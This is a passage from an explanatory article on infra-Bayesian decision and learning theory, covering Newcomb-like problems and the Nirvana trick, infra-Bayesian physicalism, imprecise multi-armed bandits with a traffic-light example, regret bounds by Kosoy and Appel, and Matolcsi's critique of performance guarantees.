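The reply works well for someone designing an agent. If a designer sends a thousand copies of the agent into the same unknown game, copies that always say "tails" will average about 0.5 or more in either game, while copies that match the coin might average 0.25. The reply works less well for someone who wants to know how likely heads is, because the updated infradistribution only records which choices fit a particular plan for a particular set of payoffs. A Bayesian can give the same posterior to a farmer and an airline, even though they want different things from a weather forecast, but an infra-Bayesian would have to do a separate update for each.

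The rule can also require a lot of computation, because the agent needs to know how well its plan would have done on all the branches that didn't happen, and over a long life these vastly outnumber the one that did. Kosoy expects practical algorithms to use simplified updates, and suspects that an agent remembering only its current situation would lose very little in environments where it can always get back to any earlier situation.

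## Newcomb's problem and environments that respond to the agent's policy

In the game with two questions, Omega profited by predicting how Bob would answer. Predictors are a problem for any learner whose hypotheses describe only how the world responds to actions, because a predictor responds to the learner's policy, which covers what the learner would do in every situation, including those that never arise.

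*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and nobody else on the road knows which. Careful days will probably bring fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better. But if the roads fill with cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Trips then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The random trial measured the effects of both actions correctly but gave the wrong forecast for a policy of always driving carefully.

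In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that Newcomb-like problems are inherently nonrealizable, because an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating it. The model class that Wyeth and colleagues built with a reflective oracle avoids this obstacle in principle. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which introduced an earlier class of this kind, reports that a Bayes-optimal agent in an unknown environment may still never learn to act optimally.

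### Ten dollars or one

The best-known problem of this kind is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1 and a closed box. It may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Omega has already put $10 in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. (The original amounts were $1,000 and $1,000,000.)

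| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

If Omega is always right, one-boxers get $10 and two-boxers get $1. Yet in each column, two-boxing pays $1 more.

An ordinary hypothesis can describe the simplest version of this game. "One-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 1" fits everything the agent will ever see, though it doesn't explain why. Bell and colleagues point out that the standard framework also covers a predictor that foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy. The difficulty begins when Omega knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of a particular random choice.

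Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p, and Omega fills the closed box with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 1. The agent's overall average is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 9p + 1,

which is highest at p = 1. But what each action earns depends on p, so no hypothesis that assigns a fixed average reward to each action is right for every policy.

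### What value-based learners settle on

Many reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards, are value-based, meaning that they estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner one-boxes 90% of the time, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $10, so it shifts towards two-boxing. Once it one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to $1 and $2. Two-boxing still has the higher average, so the learner keeps shifting towards it and ends up with about $1 a round.

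Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate, and in the long run it takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If its policy converges at all, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which every action it takes is the best available, given that policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. (A learner that stops trying two-boxing early on can get stuck on one-boxing, but only because it no longer checks the alternative.)

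A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the rewards and in what happens next. A learner may still fail to find one. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the city he predicts the traveller will choose. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't converge to this policy, because it never gives the two actions equal probability.

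Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's own probabilities, with a win scoring 1 and a loss scoring −10. The learners cycled through the three moves, and the cycles kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that the learners never settle, but haven't proved it.

These failures come from assigning values to actions. Earlier researchers showed that a learner that assigns values to whole policies converges to the best policy it considers. Infra-Bayesianism also evaluates whole policies, but it can build its hypotheses from environments that respond only to actions.

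### A reward for proving the predictor wrong

The maximin rule doesn't solve Newcomb's problem by itself. If a credal set contains one environment with a full box and one with an empty box, the worst-case payoff is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes.

Diffractor and Kosoy's solution, the "Nirvana trick", is to write a prediction of the agent's actions into each environment and give the agent a maximal reward, called Nirvana, if it ever contradicts the prediction.

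| | Environment that predicted one-boxing | Environment that predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The worst case is now always the environment with the correct prediction, so the agent one-boxes. The agent never receives Nirvana. The reward keeps an environment with a wrong prediction from being the worst case. Each environment in the set still responds only to actions, but the choice of policy determines which environment is the worst case and therefore sets the policy's value.

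In the first version of the trick, Nirvana is worth an infinite amount. This works only if policies are deterministic. An agent that tossed a coin to decide between one-boxing and two-boxing would have a 50% chance of contradicting either prediction. Its worst-case expected reward would therefore be infinite, and it would prefer the coin to choosing either action deterministically, even though the infinite reward doesn't exist. An agent can still use a random device if the device is treated as part of the environment. The agent's action is then to press the device's button, which Omega can predict even if it can't predict the result.

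In the second version, the agent gets the highest ordinary reward in every round from then on. This version is mathematically cleaner and fits better with learning theory, but it handles fewer problems. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the same sequence, explains that the expected gain from Nirvana has to outweigh whatever the agent loses through the wrong prediction. A finite reward may be too small if the agent is very unlikely to get a chance to contradict the prediction, or gets one only in the distant future.

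### Predictions that the agent cannot contradict

Suppose the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses, and Omega puts in the $10 only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing the money. The best policy is to one-box if the money is there and take both boxes if it isn't. This earns 10 when Omega predicts correctly. But in an environment where Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing the money, the agent finds the box empty, takes both and earns 1. Because it never sees the money, it can't show that the prediction was wrong and never reaches Nirvana, so even an infinite Nirvana reward makes no difference. The policy's worst case is therefore 1, the same as for always two-boxing, and the agent is indifferent between the two policies.

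Now suppose that when Omega predicts two-boxing, it fills the box by mistake one time in a hundred. If Nirvana is worth N, the environment with the wrong prediction gives the same policy

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × N,

which is more than 10 only if N is above 901. An infinite Nirvana is always enough. If N were 100, the agent would value this policy at only 1.99, and would rather accept a sure $5 than play a game in which it would earn $10.

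*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses the term pseudocausal for problems in which a wrong prediction always leaves the agent some chance of contradicting it. Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives a precise condition. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal if it differs from π* only in situations that never arise under π. The game with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor is not pseudocausal. "Always two-box" differs from the best policy only when the box is full, which never happens to an agent that always two-boxes, but it earns 1 instead of 10.

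Perfect predictors therefore cause difficulty when the agent must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when it must make a bad situation worse to keep that situation from arising. The original Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus, and two other standard puzzles are all pseudocausal.

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay sends a letter demanding $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average.

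In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing.

The two best-known decision theories recommend different actions in these problems. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value given that the agent chooses it, whether or not the action causes the good result.

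| | Best policy in advance | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | two-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | refuse |

An infra-Bayesian agent with the right hypothesis chooses the best policy in all three. In counterfactual mugging, it still pays after seeing heads because its update rule accounts for the tails branch.

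### From a trick to a contradiction

Nirvana seems arbitrary, since nobody believes that surprising a predictor earns a huge reward. Diffractor later wrote that Nirvana had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows when the mathematics is as elegant as possible.

The reason is that removing members from a set can raise its worst case but never lower it. If an action contradicts the prediction, no consistent course of events remains, so the set is empty and its worst case is the highest possible value. This value is infinity if payoffs have no upper limit, and 1 if they must be between 0 and 1. The two versions of Nirvana correspond to these two conventions.

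Gelb's formulation does without a special reward. It uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of payoffs, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. It also allows the probabilities in a hypothesis to add up to less than one, and treats the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. (The approach is "fuzzy" because a distribution can then belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1.)

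If a homeowner would pay the blackmailer but the prediction was refusal, the letter arrives only if there are termites, with probability 0.01. Paying contradicts the prediction, which eliminates that 0.01 probability and its million-dollar loss, leaving a 0.99 probability of no termites and no loss. The expected loss in this environment is zero, so the worst case is the environment where the prediction was payment, and paying has an expected loss of $10,990.

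Because losses are bounded, this corresponds to a finite Nirvana. In the game with transparent boxes and occasional mistakes, an agent playing a single round is indifferent between the best policy and always two-boxing. If the game repeats, a wrong prediction becomes more likely to be revealed, and with enough rounds the agent prefers the best policy. Gelb states a general theorem that, for any pseudocausal problem, policies that become optimal for the infra-Bayesian model as the agent gives more weight to the future also become optimal for the problem itself.

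### Imperfect predictors, and the case for two-boxing

If Omega is right with probability α, a policy of always one-boxing earns 10α on average. Always two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, because Omega fills the box only by mistake. The two are equal when

10α = 10(1 − α) + 1, or α = 0.55.

If Omega predicts with accuracy 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. If Omega guesses at random, one-boxing earns 5 and two-boxing earns 6. With Nozick's original amounts, one-boxing earns more on average whenever the accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

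Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian program on this game, averaging the results over 1,000 episodes. It one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, two-boxed when it was below, and earned the best possible average reward throughout. The approach also succeeded in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

This tested only how the program chooses, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that it had nothing left to learn. They also let its model depend directly on the policy, so it didn't need Nirvana. Any agent that had the same information and compared whole policies would have made the same choices.

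A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why one shouldn't keep Bayesian beliefs and just switch to updateless decision theory, which follows whichever policy looked best before any evidence arrived. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that the two approaches agree on a single known problem. When there is a set of possible problems, the infra-Bayesian agent picks the policy with the best worst case. The post calls its treatment of the puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. It describes learning such a problem from a broad prior as the more interesting question.

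Gelb's theorem is a step in that direction, since an agent whose hypotheses include the model of Newcomb's problem must eventually one-box to keep its regret low. The agent doesn't need to know how Omega makes its predictions, but its hypotheses must include the rule that connects the prediction to the money.

Causal decision theorists agree that one-boxers leave richer but deny that this makes one-boxing the right choice. When the agent chooses, Omega has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and the choice cannot change its contents. Taking both boxes therefore pays $1 more whatever the closed box contains, and a friend who could see inside would always advise it. Causal decision theorists say one-boxers leave richer because Omega has decided to reward people it expects to leave a dollar behind. On their view, two-boxers never had a full box to take and got as much as possible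 from the boxes on offer. Causal decision theorists can also agree that it would pay to become a one-boxer before Omega makes its prediction.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether to judge the act or the policy. A company that decides how thousands of cars drive should clearly judge the policy, because other drivers will respond to it. The causal argument is much harder to dismiss when someone faces the boxes only once and never expected to.

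### Taking away the border between agent and world

So far, every hypothesis has had a fixed border between the agent and its environment, with actions going out and observations coming in. But a real agent is part of the world, which existed before it and can alter or destroy it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel developed after the original sequence, is an attempt to remove this border.

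Kosoy explained to Filan why the border also distorts learning. The laws of physics aren't a complete hypothesis for an ordinary agent, because they don't specify what its camera will show. The agent also needs rules for translating particles into pixels, and these are far more complicated than the laws themselves. If someone throws a towel over the camera, all the pixels go black. The hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black" is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics when described in pixels, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses takes it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it because the laws of physics give that camera no special role.

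A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the universe from outside. It is a set of joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The agent knows its own program and looks for places where the universe is running it. Kosoy and Appel define a universe as running a program if the universe would look different depending on the program's output. Suppose the agent's program, given a view of a red room as input, decides which hand to raise. If the universe would look different depending on that decision, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

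The consequence of the theory that Kosoy finds weirdest is the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a program not run. However detailed the agent's description of the universe, a finer description might reveal more programs running underneath, so the agent can't be certain that any given program isn't running. Since it plans for the worst case, it assumes that a program it dislikes is running anyway and sees no point in trying to prevent it. If a suffering person counts as a program, the agent can't prefer that fewer suffering people exist. Kosoy said that they had various speculations about this principle but no good understanding of it, which is a serious gap in a theory of how agents should act.

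The agent also cares only about which programs run and what they output, so it values a simulated forest as much as a real one. It also doesn't care whether the universe runs one copy of the agent or eighty, provided they all have the same history. Kosoy defends this by asking what would count as a second copy. Two computers in separate rooms might count as two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors would too.

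Kosoy and Appel's original article on physicalism proved no bounds on the agent's losses. Kosoy expected that simple bounds were within reach, for example when the agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that adds almost nothing to its losses. Even these bounds require limiting which choices the agent is responsible for. Someone might run the agent's program with false memories, and if the agent were responsible for its choices in such cases, it could never rely on its memory enough to learn. The theory therefore counts only choices that follow from an unbroken history of the agent's own observations and actions.

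## Setting traffic lights, and learning when each hypothesis allows many outcomes

Limits on an agent's losses are easier to prove when the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. In a very simple version with three roads, one runs from a residential neighbourhood to a beach, another from the neighbourhood to a cinema, and a through road crosses both. Each day an algorithm decides how long the lights at the two junctions stay red and green, then counts the trips on each road and works out how long drivers waited.

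The average number of trips on the through road is the same every day, and so is the average number of leisure trips, to the beach and the cinema combined. The algorithm isn't given either average. The residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema unpredictably. Their choice might depend on the weather, the films on offer or the lights themselves, since they know the settings before they leave home.

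A driver meets a red light with a probability equal to the share of the time that it is red, and then waits for half its length on average. Suppose the lights at each junction repeat every 60 seconds and are red for leisure drivers for b of those seconds. A leisure driver then waits (b/60) × (b/2) = b²/120 seconds on average, and a driver on the through road waits (60 − b)²/120 seconds. With an average of 1,000 leisure trips and 500 through trips a day, the total waiting time in seconds is:

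| Red time for leisure drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds at both junctions | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 seconds on the beach road, 50 on the cinema road | 10,417 | 27,917 |

The first setting keeps the total at 15,000 no matter how the residents divide their trips, and no other setting has a better worst case. If the through road averaged 2,000 trips, the best choice would be 48 seconds at both junctions, for a total of 24,000. Choosing 30 seconds would give 37,500. The algorithm therefore has to learn the two averages, but it doesn't have to predict where the residents will go.

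### Why the usual bandit theories don't fit

Learning theorists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, a learner picks an action, or "arm", and sees only the outcome of that action.

In a stochastic bandit, every action has a fixed probability distribution of rewards. The standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), estimates each action's reward optimistically, as its average so far plus a margin that shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. The learner takes the action with the highest estimate. If that estimate is right, the action is the best one, and if it is too high, trying the action brings it down. The traffic doesn't fit this theory, because the split between beach and cinema has no fixed distribution and may respond to earlier settings.

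In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change in any way. As with exponential weights, the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best single action in hindsight. This works when there are few actions, but the city has many. If the algorithm chose the red and green times at both junctions separately, in whole seconds from 10 to 60, there would be 51⁴, or about 6.8 million, settings. Trying each for one day would take over 18,000 years.

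When the set of actions is large, the adversarial theory needs each day's reward to depend on the action in some regular way, such as linearly, so that the learner can use the result of one setting to learn about others. Drivers can break any such pattern, for example by all switching from the beach to the cinema as soon as a red light lasts longer than 40 seconds.

Kosoy makes the weaker assumption that the set of possible outcome distributions depends on the action in a regular way. The actual distribution can be anywhere in that set. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses and on some fixed feature of the patient. Symptom B follows no pattern that anyone understands. The chance of symptom C depends on the doses, the patient and which of the other two symptoms are present. A hypothesis can specify the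 chances for A and C without specifying the chance of B.

### Regret against the best guarantee

In this theory, a model M maps each action a to a credal set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. The action's guaranteed reward, f_M(a), is the lower expectation of the reward under M(a), and the best guarantee, V_M, is the maximum of f_M(a) over all actions. In each round, an imaginary opponent called "nature" sees the action and the history, then picks any distribution from M(a). Regret over T rounds, as with the coin whose bias was between 0.4 and 0.6, is T·V_M minus the learner's expected total reward in the worst environment that M allows.

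In the traffic example, reward is minus the waiting time, so V_M is −15,000. This benchmark is modest, because during a long run of beach days, someone who knew that the run would continue could have kept the total waiting time near 10,400. Kosoy accepts the modest benchmark in exchange for assuming so little about the drivers.

Several models can be true at once. Suppose one model contains only the two averages, and a second adds that the expected number of beach trips is 800 every day. Under the second model, the best settings are about 23 seconds of red on the beach road and 43 on the cinema road, which bring the expected total down to about 13,500. Now suppose a learner's regret over 1,000 days is at most 300,000 seconds against each model. If the first model is true, the learner's average daily total is at most 15,300. If the second is also true, the total is at most 13,800, even if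 the learner doesn't know that the second model is true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every model in the class always earns about as much as the best guarantee among the true models, or more.

The learner also has to observe more than its reward. If it observed only the total waiting time, it couldn't tell heavy traffic from an unlucky split of trips between beach and cinema. The trip counts let it distinguish the two.

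### Optimism about guarantees

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise UCB), keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It finds the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis. One day's counts are weak evidence, so it repeats this action until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially. Then it drops the hypotheses that are too far from this average and starts again with the rest.

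Optimism can work even if outcomes are the worst the true hypothesis allows. Suppose the most optimistic remaining hypothesis guarantees a total wait of at most 12,000 seconds, while the true one guarantees only 15,000. If drivers wait 12,000 seconds or less, the algorithm may never discard the wrong hypothesis, but it beats its benchmark of 15,000. If they wait longer on average, the trip counts can't fit a hypothesis whose worst case is 12,000, and the algorithm will eventually drop it.

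Kosoy proved that the expected regret of IUCB over N rounds is at most of the order of

Z² √N,

leaving out logarithms and some constants, where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses. Average regret per round therefore halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, because IUCB takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis. If the hypotheses that would lead the learner to a wrong action all differ from the truth by some minimum margin, the regret grows only like a power of the logarithm of N.

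The traffic example is an easy case for IUCB, since every setting of the lights reveals the same two averages. The medical example is harder, because the doctor may be able to learn how a patient responds to a drug only by prescribing it.

Kosoy's theorem requires each hypothesis to constrain the average outcome by equations, such as "leisure trips average 1,000", and not by inequalities, such as "at most 1,000". This is because one of the theorem's constants depends on the angle at which the constraints meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes, and it grows without limit as that angle shrinks to zero. Kosoy constructed problems with very small angles, in which the constraints are close to being inequalities. In D dimensions, the regret of any algorithm on these problems grows at least like N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, so halving the average regret can take about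 a thousand times as many rounds. Inequalities do not cause this problem when there are only a few actions, because a learner can try every action repeatedly and favour the one with the best average.

### How much regret a learner can suffer without learning

Appel and Kosoy dropped the requirement of equations and asked what determines how hard any class of models is to learn. Their answer adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that assign a single distribution to each action. Roughly, it measures how much a learner can lose per round while getting almost no information about which model is true. If the coefficient is small, a learner that keeps losing must also keep getting such information.

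Let M̂ be the learner's current estimate, which gives one distribution for each action. The coefficient is

dec_ε(M̂) = min over p, max over w, of Σ w(M) E[ V_M − f_M̂(a) ],

subject to Σ w(M) E[ D²(M̂(a), M(a)) ] ≤ ε².

The learner chooses p, the probabilities with which it takes each action a, and E is the average over actions drawn from p. An opponent then chooses w, which assigns each model in the class a weight, with the weights adding up to at most one. D² is the squared Hellinger distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution in M(a). It is zero if the estimate lies in M(a), because such an estimate doesn't contradict the model.

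Suppose a learner can take a sure 0.5 or a ticket that pays 1 if it wins. Under one model the ticket wins with probability exactly 0.5, and under another with probability at least 0.6. The learner currently estimates this probability at 0.5. If it always takes the sure 0.5, it gets no evidence about the ticket, so the distance is zero. The opponent can then put all the weight on the second model, and the learner may be losing 0.1 a round.

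If the learner always takes the ticket, the squared Hellinger distance from 0.5 to the nearest allowed value, 0.6, is about 0.0051. With ε² = 0.001, the opponent can give the second model a weight of at most about 0.2, so the coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.02. A learner that minimizes the coefficient therefore tries the ticket, even though both options look equally good under its estimate.

The algorithm that Appel and Kosoy use, called Estimations to Decisions, chooses its action probabilities in this way every round. It also drops any model whose total distance from the estimates has become too large. Its regret over T rounds is at most

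2T · dec_ε + (total overestimate of reward) + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec_ε is the largest coefficient that any estimate could give, β is a limit on the estimates' total squared distance from a true model, and δ is the probability that the limits on the estimates fail. If β stays constant and dec_ε shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows like √T.

### A betting market as estimator

The estimates come from a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 work, with a bettor for each model who profits if the model is true and the forecast conflicts with it. For example, one bettor's model is "the ticket wins with probability at least 0.6". When the market's forecast is 0.5, Appel and Kosoy's rule raises this bettor's wealth by about 10% if the ticket wins and lowers it by about 10% if it loses. The bet is fair at the market's odds, but if the true chance is 0.6, the bettor's wealth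 grows by about 2% a round on average.

The market sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. With |H| models, each model's bettor starts with a share of 1/(2|H|), so its wealth can multiply by at most 2|H| before it owns everything. This limits how far the forecasts can stray from a true model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared distance over all rounds is at most

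ln(2|H|/δ).

This limit is about 12.2 for 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, and about 19.1 for a million models. It doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If the ticket's true chance of winning is at least 0.6 and the learner keeps taking it, the forecast can stay at 0.5 for at most about 2,400 rounds. Kosoy's 2017 theorem proved only eventual convergence, without a bound on the number of rounds. The new bound is close to the one for ordinary Bayesian updating with the same number of hypotheses.

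A second problem arises only with credal sets. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the action always yields 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is compatible with the model, so that model's bettor has nothing to bet on, but the learner overestimates its reward. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. With δ = 0.01, this bettor keeps the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds below about 470, or 0.047 a round.

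### Which classes are learnable

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm's worst regret over the class grows no faster than T^p for some p below one, so that its average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as T^(p−1). A problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and some estimator's total error grows more slowly than T. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

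The coefficient predicts the exact rate less well. If it shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2), so the true rate could be anywhere between them. Foster and colleagues had come much closer to matching the upper and lower bounds for ordinary models with single distributions.

For the bandits that Kosoy studied in 2024, the new method reduces the factor Z² to Z. With ten dimensions, this means that about a hundredth as many rounds are needed to reach a given average regret. Earlier work had shown that regret in ordinary linear bandits, a special case of Kosoy's, must grow in proportion to the dimension, so no method can improve on this factor in general.

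Appel and Kosoy's other improvement concerns environments with states. In a Markov decision process, each action in each state leads to a new state and a reward with fixed probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, a credal set replaces these probabilities, and nature picks from it at every step. The learner plays many episodes, all starting in the same state. Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as one round, in which the "action" is the learner's policy and the outcome is everything that happens.

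For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of the order of

H √(S³ A T),

leaving out logarithms, whereas the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). To bring the average regret per episode down to a hundredth of its initial scale takes about 10,000 episodes at the new rate and a million at the old one, if everything else is equal. Everything else isn't quite equal, because the new bound grows much faster with the number of states. On the same scale of rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes the smaller of the two only after about S⁷A episodes. For ten states and four actions that is 40 million.

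The proof uses a simplification that would also help a practical learner. A full robust model describes what every action might do in every state. Appel and Kosoy show that the learner can aim for low regret against much simpler models, which recommend one action in each state and give a lower bound on that action's value. Every full model has a simple substitute that is true whenever the full model is, and low regret against the substitute implies low regret against the full model.

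The new results don't include an efficient algorithm. Neither the 2024 thesis nor the 2025 paper limits the computation a learner may use. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √T regret on robust Markov decision processes with computation that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Other researchers had such an algorithm for games against an opponent whose moves the learner can see. Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for their purpose, because a city can't see which distribution nature picks.

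### Secret codes and irreversible mistakes

The modest benchmark makes some of these results possible. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem that in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. A lock with 20 switches illustrates how this happens. In each episode the learner sets every switch to left or right, and at the end receives a reward of 1 if the settings match a secret code and 0 otherwise. The best policy in hindsight is to enter the code every time, but there are 2²⁰ possible codes, more than a million, and each wrong attempt rules out only one.

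The learner's model is only that the final reward may be anything from 0 to 1. The reward could be 0 whatever the learner does, so the best guarantee is 0 and the learner has no regret, even though it hasn't opened the lock. The maximin benchmark makes the problem learnable by comparing the learner only with the best reward that a policy could guarantee.

Irreversible mistakes are a problem under either benchmark. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, turning left at the start leads to Heaven, with the best reward in every later round, and turning right leads to Hell, with the worst. In the other, the directions are reversed. If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that turns left with probability q has expected regret of about (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second. One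 of these is at least T/2, so no policy learns both worlds.

Credal sets don't help, because an ordinary environment is a model whose sets have one member each. Merging the two worlds into a single credal set would remove the regret, but only by lowering the benchmark. Bandits and repeated episodes avoid the problem because every round starts afresh. In the traffic example, bad settings may annoy drivers for a day, but they can't permanently change how many trips people make. If residents moved away because of the lights, the averages would change and the model would be false.

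An agent whose actions have lasting effects can still learn if it can always recover from them. Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's for classes of hypotheses with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever nature does. These classes are learnable in the weaker sense that average regret tends to zero, however slowly, as the agent gives more weight to the future. The real world doesn't meet this condition. As Matolcsi says, it is full of traps, most notably death, and neither classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of how to act among them.

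### Predictions that allow more than one outcome

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies the simpler task of predicting which outcomes are possible, without probabilities or rewards. Someone might want to learn how a car can move without assuming anything about its driver. A parked car may stay where it is or pull away, but it can only accelerate so fast. A hypothesis h therefore gives a set of allowed outcomes h(x) for every situation x, and the learner also predicts a set, α. If the outcome is y, the prediction is correct when

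y ∈ α ⊆ h(x), where h is the true hypothesis.

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the outcome is outside its set. It makes an underconfidence mistake if its set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis forbids. It never directly observes underconfidence mistakes, because an outcome that can't happen looks the same as one that could have happened but didn't.

Suppose a car keeps passing through 1,000 junctions. An unseen barrier prevents left turns at one junction, while the others allow both directions. The learner can predict "right" at each junction until it sees the car turn left there, and "either" from then on. It makes at most 999 mistakes, and Kosoy shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer over a long enough sequence. If each of 1,000 hypotheses instead gave one definite answer every time, the halving algorithm would make at most nine mistakes.

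With an unlimited number of junctions, that method could be wrong every time. Over 10,000 turns, the learner can do better by predicting "either" at each junction until the car has turned right there 100 times without ever turning left, and then predicting "right". It makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes at the barrier. Each overconfidence mistake comes after 100 right turns at the same junction, so 10,000 turns allow at most 100 of them. The total is at most 200, or 2√N for N turns with a threshold of √N.

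Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithms, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is either constant, grows like √N or grows like N, depending on the class. In ordinary online prediction with definite answers, the √N rate does not occur. These results assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and never fails, so a single left turn at the barrier would break the guarantee. Kosoy leaves the nonrealizable case aside, but as with incomplete models, a hypothesis can be true without describing the driver.

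### Matolcsi's hot stove

Matolcsi's main complaint is that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in its class may still behave foolishly in a world outside that class. Infra-Bayesianism was meant to solve this problem, but Matolcsi found its general guarantees "pretty weak", although better than the classical ones.

One of Matolcsi's examples can be told with a stove and the weather. The agent's loss is 3 on a rainy day and 0 on a dry day, and touching a hot stove adds 1 and never helps. The agent follows a strange rule of touching the stove every day as long as rainy and dry days have strictly alternated. Its hypotheses all have the form "the chance of rain each day is between p and q".

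If q is below 1, a long alternating sequence is extremely unlikely, so the rule adds almost nothing to the expected loss. If q is 1, nature can make it rain every day, for a loss of 3 a day. Alternating weather would make the agent burn its hand, but the average loss would be 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 a day, so constant rain is still the worst case. The rule therefore has very low regret under every hypothesis, yet if the weather does alternate, the agent burns its hand every day.

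Adding the hypothesis "the weather alternates" would rule out this behaviour, but the agent could have a similar rule for some other sequence. Credal sets do help here. Suppose it rains exactly on the days whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1). About 61% of numbers are square-free, and no hypothesis with finitely many states describes the whole sequence. A classical learner limited to such hypotheses might touch the stove whenever it sees this sequence and still have low regret.

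An infra-Bayesian learner can include the partial law "it never rains on days divisible by 4 or 9". Under this law, nature can make it rain on at most two-thirds of days, so an agent that leaves the stove alone loses at most 2 a day on average. An agent that follows the bad rule would lose 3 × 0.61 + 1, or about 2.8, a day on average if nature followed the square-free sequence, which the law allows. An agent with low regret against the law therefore can't follow the bad rule, even though the law only partly describes the sequence.

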